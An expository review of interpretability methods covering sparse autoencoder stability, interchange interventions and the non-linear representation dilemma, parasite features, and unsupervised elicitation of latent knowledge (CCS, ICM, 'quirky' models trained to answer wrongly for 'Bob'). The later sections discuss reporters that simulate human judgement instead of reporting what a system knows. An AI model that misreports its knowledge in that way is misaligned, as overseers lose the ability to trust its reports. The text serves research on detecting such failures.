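Gerasimov and colleagues got a more favourable result. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed, and counted an entry as reappearing if another run contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most entries fell into two groups, one that reappeared nearly every time and a smaller one that almost never did.

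Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable entries from the reconstruction, and separately removed four times as many unstable ones, because those were active less often. Removing the stable entries did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions. Unstable entries tended to respond to superficial patterns such as word fragments and punctuation.

Although the unstable entries differed from run to run, they lay in much the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the runs produce different axes within a shared subspace, just as an analyst could choose any rotation of the two Gaussian variables. In an artificial version of the problem, the autoencoders recovered the subspace that contained the true features but not the features themselves. If the same happens in real networks, an analyst can make claims about the entries as a group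 that would be false of any single entry. The shared region isn't small, though, since by one measure it spans about 60% of the available dimensions.

More training data keeps making the entries more reproducible long after the reconstruction has stopped improving much. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens, or word pieces. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, training on 5 million tokens gave a reconstruction only modestly worse than the reference, but just 2% of the entries closely matched entries in the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Looser matches can pair entries that most people would consider different features. In another design, one such pair matched an entry for the word "average" with an entry for mathematical formatting.

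Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the dictionaries learned from smaller and larger samples converge if, among other conditions, training finds a best solution and all the best solutions contain the same features. The last condition is identifiability, so more data helps only if the features are identifiable.

Nelson and colleagues' distinction implies that even perfect agreement between runs wouldn't show that the entries are the network's own variables. If merging "dog" with "golden retriever" lowers the training loss, every run may merge them even if the network represents them separately.

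### When the method is still useful

An analyst who already knows which concept to look for usually does better with a supervised probe. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this with sentences that they had labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. The probes beat the autoencoders by a wide margin unless two concepts were almost perfectly correlated in the training data. Most of the autoencoders' entries responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many entries, typically about ten. Taken together, the entries contained nearly all the information about every concept in a form that a simple classifier could read. The autoencoders had therefore recovered the concepts up to a linear transformation, but not one by one. (Changing a single entry often altered several concepts in the model's output, even though the entry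 had seemed specific to one.)

One kind of autoencoder in that study learned from the differences between paired sentences in which some concepts had changed. As its theory predicts, it stayed accurate even when two of the concepts were perfectly correlated in the training data. Like a second environment, the pairs provide information that separate activations don't contain. An analyst who can collect such pairs therefore has more reason to trust the result than one who relies on sparsity alone.

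Sparse autoencoders are most useful when the analyst doesn't know what to look for. A probe for flattery can't reveal that a reward model also favours responses with numbered lists, because someone has to think of that feature before training a probe for it. An autoencoder might find an entry that is active on such lists, and even a false or incomplete entry can lead the analyst to the right idea. Its failure to find a feature is much weaker evidence, because the autoencoders missed many rare features in the artificial trials.

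If an autoencoder entry seems to represent flattery, the analyst can retrain the autoencoder with several seeds to see whether the entry reappears. The analyst can also look for obviously flattering responses where the entry is inactive, since absorption causes such gaps. The next step is to write pairs of responses of equal length, with and without compliments, and train a probe on the network's original activations. The evidence that the variable is flattery then comes from these pairs, while the autoencoder serves only to suggest it.

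## Testing whether a network uses the variable found in it

A probe trained on such pairs may read flattery accurately from a reward model's activations even if the model ignores flattery when it scores responses. For example, suppose we add a neuron that is 1 when a response contains compliments and 0 when it doesn't, and connect its output to nothing. A probe can read flattery perfectly from this neuron, but every response gets the same score as before.

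Networks compute some things they don't need for the task at hand. A probe can also pick up a by-product of the real cause. Joshi and colleagues give the example of activations that predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request. These activations might produce the refusal, or something in an earlier layer might produce both the activations and the refusal. To tell these cases apart, an analyst has to change the activations and watch what the chatbot does.

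### Swapping a value between two inputs

Setting activations to arbitrary values may break the network, so researchers often use values from its run on a different input. In this method, called an interchange intervention, they run the network on a base input and a source input, copy the activations thought to hold the variable from the source run into the base run, and let the base run finish. They then compare the output with a proposed algorithm's prediction for the same swap.

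*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. Two different shapes beside two different faces, for example, get a "yes". A natural algorithm sets $B_1$ to 1 if the first pair differs and 0 if it matches, sets $B_2$ likewise for the second pair, and answers "yes" if $B_1 = B_2$.

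A simplified version of their network receives four objects, each coded as 0 or 1, and computes

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \max(0, x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \max(0, x_4 - x_3).$$

The network outputs $|(h_1 + h_2) - (h_3 + h_4)|$, where 0 means "yes" and anything else means "no". An analyst suspects that $h_1$ and $h_2$ together hold $B_1$.

In the base input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the network outputs $|0 - 1| = 1$, or "no". In the source input (1, 0, 0, 0), the first pair differs. If the base run had the source's $B_1$, both pairs would count as differing and the algorithm would output "yes". Copying the source's $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0$ into the base run makes the network output $|1 - 1| = 0$, which is also "yes".

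Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. In this example it is 100% over all pairs of inputs. If the analyst had guessed that $h_1$ alone holds $B_1$ and swapped only $h_1$, the accuracy would have been 66%, because $h_1$ stays at zero when the first object is 0 and the second is 1. An algorithm that correctly predicts the effects of all the relevant interventions is called a causal abstraction of the network, which leaves out most of the network's detail but keeps the causes and effects.

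### Searching for the variable

The variables in trained networks seldom occupy separate groups of neurons. Geiger and other colleagues had earlier trained a network on the two-pairs task and found no set of neurons that behaved like the algorithm's variables, but they did find such variables after rotating the activations.

An alignment map is an invertible function that re-expresses the activations in new coordinates. The analyst applies the map $\phi$ to the activations from both runs, copies the chosen coordinates from the source run to the base run, and converts the result back with $\phi^{-1}$ before the network continues. Distributed alignment search trains $\phi$ so that the network's answers after these swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. The analyst then measures how often the answers match on swaps that weren't used in training.

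Training the map this way creates a risk, because a flexible map may produce the predicted behaviour by itself. Geiger and colleagues give an example, which we can adapt to the same task. Suppose a second network has a neuron $u$ that is 1 if the first pair differs, and a neuron $o$ that computes the final answer in one step from all four objects (0 for "yes", 1 for "no"). The output depends only on $o$, so $u$ is idle. Now use the map

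$$(u, o) \mapsto (u,\; u \oplus o),$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 otherwise. The second coordinate turns out to be $B_2$. For the base input above, $u = 0$ and $o = 1$, so the coordinates are (0, 1). Copying the first coordinate from the source gives (1, 1), and converting back gives $o = 1 \oplus 1 = 0$. The network now answers "yes", as the algorithm predicted.

The same thing happens for every pair of inputs, so the accuracy is 100%, even though changing $u$ directly would never affect the output. The map turned a change in the idle neuron into a change in the neuron that affects the output.

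### Any network can match any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this problem is general. If analysts may use any alignment map they like, some map gives 100% accuracy for any algorithm and any network that meet these conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
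- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm, with a neuron for each variable in a suitable order and at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network and the algorithm both give the right answer on every ordinary input.

The proof builds the map as a lookup table. Each input produces its own activations, so the activations identify the input. For each input, the map writes the value that the algorithm's variable would have into one coordinate and keeps everything else in the others. A swap may create a combination of coordinates that no input produces. The map can be defined to convert this combination back to any unused activations, including some that make the network give the algorithm's answer. Such activations always remain, because there are only countably many combinations but uncountably many activations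 that lead to each answer. Repeating the construction layer by layer covers algorithms with several steps.

The proof holds regardless of how the network reaches its answers, so perfect accuracy with an unrestricted map provides no evidence about how it reaches them. But such a map might be impossible to learn in practice, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments.

Sutter and colleagues first trained a small network on the two-pairs task. With linear maps, accuracy for the natural algorithm fell sharply at the third layer, which an analyst might take as evidence of where the network keeps its variables. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was close to perfect at every layer. The most complex map reached over 80% even on an untrained network with random weights. But no map did better than about 50% for an algorithm that copies the first object and works out the rest in one step. Sutter and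 colleagues think their maps weren't powerful enough for this algorithm, while Geiger and colleagues take the result as a sign that the maps in the theorem can be very hard to find.

The second experiment used language models from the Pythia family on the indirect-object task. In this task, a sentence mentions Juana and Kristi and breaks off just before saying who Kristi gave something to, and the model has to add "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a single variable, which records whether the giver was the first or the second person named. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These models can't do the task, so they don't meet the theorem's last condition. But their random activations still contain information about the names, and the map can learn the remaining computation.

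Simpler maps became sufficient as the model trained. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect before training and throughout it. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and a linear map came close only in the fully trained model. A simple map that suffices is therefore better evidence that the network uses the variable than a complex one. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so even they may have learned part of the task.

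The learned maps also failed on test sentences with names that weren't in their training data, as something like a lookup table would. This suggests that a useful check for any map is to test it on inputs that weren't in its training data.

### Many explanations in very small networks

Even without such flexible maps, an analyst can find many explanations that pass the standard tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search extensively. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

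The study followed the two usual ways of explaining a network. An analyst can first find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces its outputs when run alone, and then interpret each neuron in it. Or the analyst can start from an algorithm and look for a place in the network where interchange interventions support it. The study found no unique circuit, interpretation of a circuit, algorithm, or place in the network for an algorithm.

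| What might have been unique | Requirement | Number that passed |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit | Reproduces the network's answers without error | 85 |
| The interpretation of a circuit | Assigns logic gates consistent with the neurons' values | About 536 per circuit on average |
| The algorithm | 100% interchange-intervention accuracy | Both of the 2 tested |
| The algorithm's location | 100% interchange-intervention accuracy | 159 across the two algorithms |

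The circuits and their interpretations alone give about 45,500 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. Keeping only the simplest still left more than one explanation.

Méloux and colleagues then trained many networks on various logic gates. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first one. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm in one location. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though not beyond four gates.

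XOR has only four input combinations, so it isn't surprising that many circuits reproduce it. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones was a somewhat harder test, but its last few layers still contained 3,209 valid circuits. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests pretrained language models on ordinary questions, checking every subset of the group of neurons that an analyst would report. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. The problem therefore also occurs in real models, but XOR networks are a poor guide to its size elsewhere.

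### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that linear maps can also make a variable look important when the network doesn't use it. Linear maps can't build arbitrary lookup tables, and many researchers had regarded them as safe. In the paper's example, a language model chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular. The model also represents whether the subject is a man or a woman, which doesn't affect that choice.

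Give the model two coordinates. The first is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and the second makes the model choose a singular verb when it is below zero and a plural verb when it is above. "The man next to the counter" might have coordinates (−1, −0.5) and "the woman next to the counter" (1, −0.5), so both get "is". Now suppose the alignment map treats the direction halfway between the two axes as the variable. The two sentences differ by (2, 0), and the part of this difference that lies along the halfway direction is (1, 1). Swapping the variable from the woman's sentence into the man's gives

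$$(-1, -0.5) + (1, 1) = (0,\, 0.5),$$

and the model now chooses "are". It looks as though the model gives women plural verbs, which it never does. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output.

They proved that an invertible linear map can always do this if both directions exist and the groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to the spread within each group. Under stricter conditions, a rotation is enough. A reward model seems especially vulnerable because some direction in it must raise the score. An analyst who tests whether flattery raises the score could mistakenly link that direction to a record of flattery that the model doesn't use.

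The experiments used maps that rotate the activations and then apply a linear transformation to only two coordinates. In the language model Pythia-1B, such a map made the subject's gender control the verb's number. In another test, a sentence's topic (food or entertainment) controlled its apparent sentiment. These false results are harmless in themselves because no researcher would propose such algorithms.

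The case of addition is more worrying because the algorithm is plausible. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a 1 from the ones column to the tens. If a network represents the carry as a variable, replacing its value with the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Researchers had failed to find such a variable in Llama-3.1-8B using rotations alone, but the slightly more flexible map found one that often worked.

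Sutter, Yao and colleagues then moved the activations to many points in the two-dimensional space that the map had found. The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer. The two directions lined up much better for a variable the model probably does use, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. When the researchers removed the two-dimensional space from the activations, accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random two-dimensional spaces left it at about 99.1%. Around 45% of sums with random digits need a carry from the ones column, so accuracy should have fallen much further if the model depended on that space for the carry. This is strong evidence that it doesn't, but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for damage. The model may still represent the carry in some other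 way.

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether these variables are really false. Makelov and colleagues earlier described "interpretability illusions", in which a swap works by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. Wu and colleagues replied that using such a pathway isn't wrong in itself, and that an explanation can still be useful if it lets people predict and control the network. Sutter, Yao and colleagues answer that a parasite feature joins two directions with no causal connection in the model's normal operation. They concede that this is hard to define for a neural network, and offer only conditions that should usually be enough to establish it.

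### Deciding which explanations to accept

Many researchers allow only linear maps, which assumes that the network represents the variable linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite successful linear analyses of arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and other tasks, and argue that later layers can easily use linearly available information. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences represent those sequences nonlinearly, and an analyst who allows only linear maps could miss a variable represented this way. The restriction also fails to exclude some false variables, as parasite features show.

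Analysts could instead allow complex maps but demand more accuracy from them. This requires a measure of complexity and a rule for how much more accuracy to demand as complexity increases. For example, if a linear map reaches 85% and a four-layer map reaches 99%, analysts must decide how much of the 14-point gain should count. Researchers debated the same question for probes and never settled it. Training the same kind of map on a randomly initialised network gives a baseline, much like the null tests for sparse autoencoders. If the four-layer map also reaches 99% there, its score on the trained network is not evidence that the network learned anything. This comparison might not catch a parasite feature, though, because both of the feature's directions may come from training.

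Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but still call every such match an implementation, since the map lets someone control the network in the way the algorithm describes. They think an implementation explains something only if it helps predict what the network will do in new situations. They cite work by Huang and colleagues, in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would answer variants of a task correctly. This standard is close to Steinhardt's counterfactual criterion, and both assume that the analyst can choose new situations that would expose a bad explanation. For example, a map that works for the names Juana and Kristi should at least work for other names.

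An analyst may also accept several explanations if they agree about every intervention that matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A network copies its input $X$ into two neurons, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. On ordinary inputs, a circuit with only $A$ predicts the output perfectly, and so does one with only $B$. The two circuits are the same size, so preferring the smaller one doesn't help. But if the analyst sets $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0, the network outputs 1, while the circuit with only $B$ predicts 0. Setting $B$ to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only $A$. An analyst who can't run these experiments should report that either pathway is enough rather than pick one.

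It is hard to know which interventions matter. *Dead Salmons* used an example in which the right experiments were obvious. For language models, the evidence on whether different circuits are interchangeable is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that, in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, changing the inputs while keeping the task the same produced circuits with different structures but the same function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. Analysts therefore have to test whether alternative circuits have the same function.

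Joshi and colleagues recommend claiming only what the experiment established. If changing some activations makes a chatbot refuse more often, the analyst may say that this intervention affects refusal on the prompts tested. Calling those activations "the refusal mechanism" would also imply that the chatbot needs them to refuse and that no other part could do the same job. This approach makes the weakest assumptions about the network, but it assumes that the limited claim is enough for the decision at hand. It may be enough for a developer who only needs a direction that reliably raises or lowers a reward model's scores. But a developer who wants to stop the model from rewarding flattery also has to know whether, with that direction deleted, it would go on rewarding compliments by some other means.

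## Finding what a language model takes to be true without labels

A developer can at least test whether a reward model uses flattery by comparing its scores for responses with and without compliments. It is harder to find out whether a language model takes a statement to be true when nobody knows whether the statement is true. The model's activations may reflect a gap in a proof or a security hole in a program while it outputs whatever people tend to accept. A probe trained on human labels doesn't solve this, because the people who wrote the labels missed the flaw.

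### Two reporters that agree wherever anyone can check

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called this problem eliciting latent knowledge in 2021. For example, an AI system might maintain a company's servers while a second network, the reporter, uses the system's activations to answer questions about them. Engineers train the reporter on cases they can check, with questions such as "Are the backups intact?"

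*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of reporter that such training could produce. A direct translator reports what the system represents about the backups, while a human simulator reports what an engineer would conclude from the evidence they can see. Whenever the engineers can tell what happened, the two give the same answer, so both fit the training data perfectly. They give different answers when the backups are corrupted in a way that leaves no sign in the logs, and nobody has a correct label for that case.

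The two reporters therefore belong to the same equivalence class, and more labels of the same kind can't distinguish them. Labelling errors may even make the wrong reporter fit better. If the engineers marked some corrupted backups as intact because the logs looked fine, only the human simulator fits those labels.

One way around this is to search the activations, without human labels, for something with the properties that truth must have.

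### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that starts from the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

1. It turns each yes-or-no question $q$ into a contrast pair. For "Are cats mammals?", $x^+$ is the question followed by "Yes" and $x^-$ is the question followed by "No".
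2. It runs the model on both texts and records the activations.
3. It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the most obvious difference within a pair would be the last word.
4. It trains a linear probe that gives each text a probability $p$ of being true, by minimising the average over all questions of

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

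The consistency term on the left is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always answered 0.5 would satisfy it, so the loss also includes the confidence term on the right, which is small only when at least one of the probabilities is close to zero. The loss is 0.25 when the probe gives 0.5 to both "Yes" and "No", 0.01 when it gives 0.9 to one and 0.1 to the other, and 1.45 when it gives 0.9 to both.

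Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets. Averaged over five models, it answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. They also put a list of absurd answers before each question, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. This lowered one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations seem to have still contained the model's knowledge despite the misleading prompt, though a list of correct answers had a similar effect on the models' outputs, so the absurd list may have confused the model more than it misled it.

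### Why any yes-or-no feature will do

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy the consistency condition. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the question satisfies it. Let $h(q)$ be any such feature, for instance 1 if the question has an even number of words and 0 if it has an odd number. Now take the probe

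$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q).$$

The consistency term is $[h - (1 - (1 - h))]^2 = 0$. The confidence term is also zero, because either $h$ or $1-h$ is always zero. This probe has the lowest possible loss, and it answers "yes" to every question with an even number of words. There are $2^{1000}$ ways to answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and all of them reach zero loss.

Farquhar and colleagues also proved that, for any probe, even an imperfect one, and any set of questions, replacing $p$ with $1-p$ for both texts in each pair leaves the loss unchanged. This requires a small correction they made to the loss, so that its confidence term treats probabilities near one like probabilities near zero. An analyst can therefore turn a probe for truth into a probe for any other feature without changing the loss.

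These results concern which probes would be optimal. A linear probe can represent only the patterns of answers that the activations encode in a suitable form, and Burns and colleagues could reply that training usually finds the one that matches the truth. Their results suggest that it often does. So Farquhar and colleagues also tested what happens when another feature is available.

Researchers tested CCS on Chinchilla-70B, a language model, using prompts that asked whether a film review was positive. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random, the accuracy of CCS on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the trained probes identified the random word perfectly. In a more natural version, the prompt said that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion and largely ignored the review.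 One model tuned to follow instructions was less affected at first, but gave much the same result once Alice had repeated her opinion several times.

The effect was weaker when Alice's opinion was only implied. In the prompts, Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting point, gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but classified other topics well. Two other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer throughout.

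Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may not have found Alice's beliefs. In the version with the stated opinion, the probe may only detect whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word at the end of the prompt. But they expect beliefs to become a real problem for better methods. Representing what various political groups, believers in superstitions and famous people think would help a model predict text from the internet, and each set of opinions can be as consistent as the truth. Burns had argued in 2022 that there would be few enough of these sets for researchers to list them and pick out the model's own, but Farquhar and colleagues think there will be too many.

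The consistency condition also seems to contribute little to the method's success. Without using this condition, principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most. It scored 70.1% in Burns and colleagues' tests, barely below CCS, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agreed on individual questions more than their accuracy alone would predict. CCS works mainly because truth is often the most prominent difference within a pair.

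Some researchers have tried to make these searches less likely to pick out features other than truth. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) calculates how consistent each direction in the activations is, so an analyst can see when several features are consistent enough to qualify, though not which of them is truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) sorts the pairs into clusters and normalises each cluster separately to remove prominent features before the search starts.

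### One bit from the answer key

If a feature $h$ has zero CCS loss, so does its opposite, $1-h$. CCS therefore cannot distinguish a perfect detector of truth from a perfect detector of falsehood. PCA has the same problem because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. To measure accuracy, Burns and colleagues scored the answers with both signs and kept the higher score. Later studies, including those of Farquhar and colleagues, also used true labels to choose the sign.

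The evaluation therefore uses one bit of information that the method doesn't have, which is the correct sign for the probe. A probe that is right 71% of the time with the correct sign is right 29% of the time with the wrong one, and someone using it on questions with unknown answers wouldn't know which sign they had. Choosing the sign with labels also makes poor probes look better, because the reported accuracy can never fall below 50%. Fabien Roger found in 2023 that some probes with random weights score well when their sign is chosen this way, so a fair baseline is a random probe treated the same way.

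Burns and colleagues suggest a way to tell, without labels, which of the probe's two answers means "true". If the probe gives opposite answers to "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain", then "Paris is in both France and Spain" must be false, so the probe's answer to that statement is the one that means "false". They say only that this is possible in principle. It requires that the model can evaluate compound statements and that the probe already tracks truth.

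A few easy questions with known answers would usually be enough to choose a probe's sign. If the probe is right 71% of the time with the correct sign, checking it on 25 such questions identifies that sign in about 99% of cases. Using the same sign on hard questions assumes that it doesn't change between easy and hard ones. The check also doesn't rule out the human simulator, which gets the easy questions right too.

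### Probes on models trained to make mistakes

An analyst willing to use a few labels can train the whole probe on them. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) studied how well such a probe works when the model's output is wrong. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve datasets to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. In Bob's arithmetic, for example, the first digit of a sum is one too high, so 25 + 37 = 72. The researchers therefore knew both the correct answer and the one each model had learned to give.

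The probes were trained only on Alice's easy questions, where the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to predict either. They were then tested on Bob's hard questions, where the two differ.

The results are in AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. On average, a probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 on Bob's hard questions, and this was the floor. The ceiling was 0.87, for a probe trained on correct labels and tested on Alice's hard questions. The best probe trained on Alice's easy questions reached 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, recovering about 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best method recovered 89%.

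This is good news for supervised probes, at least in the middle layers. In later layers they sometimes switched to predicting what the model would output. The experiment is also an easier case than a system that actually misleads people, because the models had to keep track of the correct answers to answer as Alice, and most of the fine-tuning changed them only slightly. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights, the share that the best probe recovered was 69% instead of 76% in that comparison.

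CCS recovered 54% of the gap when it learned from Alice's easy questions, using their labels only to set the sign. Its main attraction is that it can also learn from questions that nobody can label. But when Mallen and colleagues gave it all the questions, including Bob's, it recovered only 15%, even with Alice's labels setting the sign. PCA fell from 54% to 36%. Mixing the two characters may have given the methods another prominent feature to find. For one model, phrasing the questions in many different ways also reduced CCS's recovery from 67% to zero, while the best supervised probe fell only from 87% to 83%.

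Someone who can't recover the truth may still be able to tell when to distrust the output. Mallen and colleagues recorded the probes' scores at every layer on Alice's easy questions and measured how far each new question's scores were from that pattern. This distance distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, without any examples of Bob's behaviour. A large distance shows only that the model is processing the question unusually, and its answer may still be true.

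### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, replaced the search through activations with a search for labels. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), looks for a set of labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another. If $x_i$ is an example and $y_i$ its label, the score of a labelled set $D$ is

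$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples}\big) - I(D).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a weight, and $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both being marked correct. If the model gives each of four labels a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other three, the sum of the logarithms is −0.42. If it gives each only 0.6, the sum is −2.04. The first set of labels looks more like the result of applying a single concept.

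There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM starts with about eight random labels and improves them gradually. It picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most probable given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and it also keeps some changes that lower the score, but fewer as the search goes on. The rule against contradictions blocks the trivial solution of giving every example the same label, which would make all the labels predictable. When the researchers removed the rule in the test on chatbot responses, the search almost always ended with that solution.

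They then fine-tuned the model on the labels it had produced. The table shows its accuracy on new examples, along with the accuracy of a CCS probe and of the same model fine-tuned on supplied labels.

| Task | ICM | Supplied labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
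| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's choice per pair) | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | not tested |

Wen and colleagues were sceptical of their own results, and one of them replicated the findings separately on a different model. If anything, the comparison overstates CCS's accuracy, because they used true labels to choose its sign and its best layer. ICM needs less of this help because its prompt contains the words "true" and "false", which the pretrained model already associates with the right kinds of statement. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, ICM's accuracy fell only moderately.

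The blog post task is the most interesting test for the problem of the two reporters. People were right only 60% of the time on this task, so a method that predicted human judgments would have scored about 60%. ICM scored nearly 80%, so it evidently drew on something in the model other than a prediction of what human judges would say, at least on a task where the prompt gave no reason to imitate them.

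The method also worked at a larger scale. Wen and colleagues used it to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on those labels, and used the reward model to train a chatbot based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the chatbot matched one trained with production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. However, another reward model scored the chatbots, so the result shows agreement with that model's standards.

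ICM can't find a concept that the pretrained model doesn't connect with the task. The researchers made up a preference for poems that mention the sun but asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, since nothing in the prompt or the model suggested that preference. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats the pretrained model as a prior in methods of this kind, and coherent labels are those the prior makes probable. Labels that followed Alice's opinion would also be easy to predict from one another, so ICM could in theory fail in the same way as CCS.

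### Harder data

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual test sets are too easy. In these sets, truth is the most prominent feature, about half the statements are true, and every question has an answer. Real tasks beyond human ability may lack all of these properties, so the researchers built datasets that each lacked one. They compared the following methods on Llama 3.1, using the 8-billion-parameter version for most tests and the 70-billion-parameter version for some.

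| Method | Labels it learns from |
|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | None |
| Bootstrapped prompting, which shows the model its own earlier answers as examples | None |
| CCS and PCA probes | None, apart from the sign |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Easy statements about which of two numbers is larger |
| CCS combined with the easy-to-hard probe | The same easy statements |
| Ensembles of 128 or 256 random probes or principal components | None, or the easy statements to set the weights |
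| Ceilings: a supervised probe, and prompting with correct examples | Correct labels for the task itself |

The researchers used bootstrapped prompting instead of ICM because it had produced similarly accurate labels with much less compute. They chose the sign of each unsupervised probe to maximise its AUROC, and the layer based on how well CCS did on the ordinary maths problems, so these choices relied on true labels too.

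**Other prominent features**  The first dataset paired a correct and an incorrect solution to each maths problem. When Canavan and colleagues added a sentence saying that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense usually lowered it by less than 2. Cluster-by-cluster normalisation didn't appreciably reduce the drop caused by the sentence about the professor.

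Some of that fall in accuracy may not reflect a flaw in the methods. A professor's opinion is normally good evidence, and the model had no information showing that this professor was guessing. If the remark changed which answer the model represented as correct, even a method that read that representation perfectly would have become less accurate.

That explanation doesn't account for the results on political statements. The researchers used public comments labeled for both factual accuracy and political leaning, which were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked for the political leaning, every method's output agreed with it. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method except the ensembles of principal components still agreed better with political leaning than with accuracy. An analyst who had tested only the first prompt would have thought the methods worked.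 A model with 8 billion parameters may contain little information about whether such statements are accurate, which would leave the methods with no comparably strong signal to find besides political leaning.

The result was similar for online comments. When the task was to identify sexually explicit comments, every method except bootstrapped prompting produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better.

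**Unbalanced data.** If an analyst wants to find malicious code and nearly all the available code is harmless, subtracting the average activations, as CCS does, could remove the signal the probe is meant to detect. Suppose truth adds 1 to some activation, falsehood subtracts 1, and a share $s$ of the claims are correct. Among the texts that affirm the claim, this contribution has an average of $2s-1$ and a variance of $4s(1-s)$. The variance is 1 when half the claims are correct, 0.04 when 99% are, and zero when all are.

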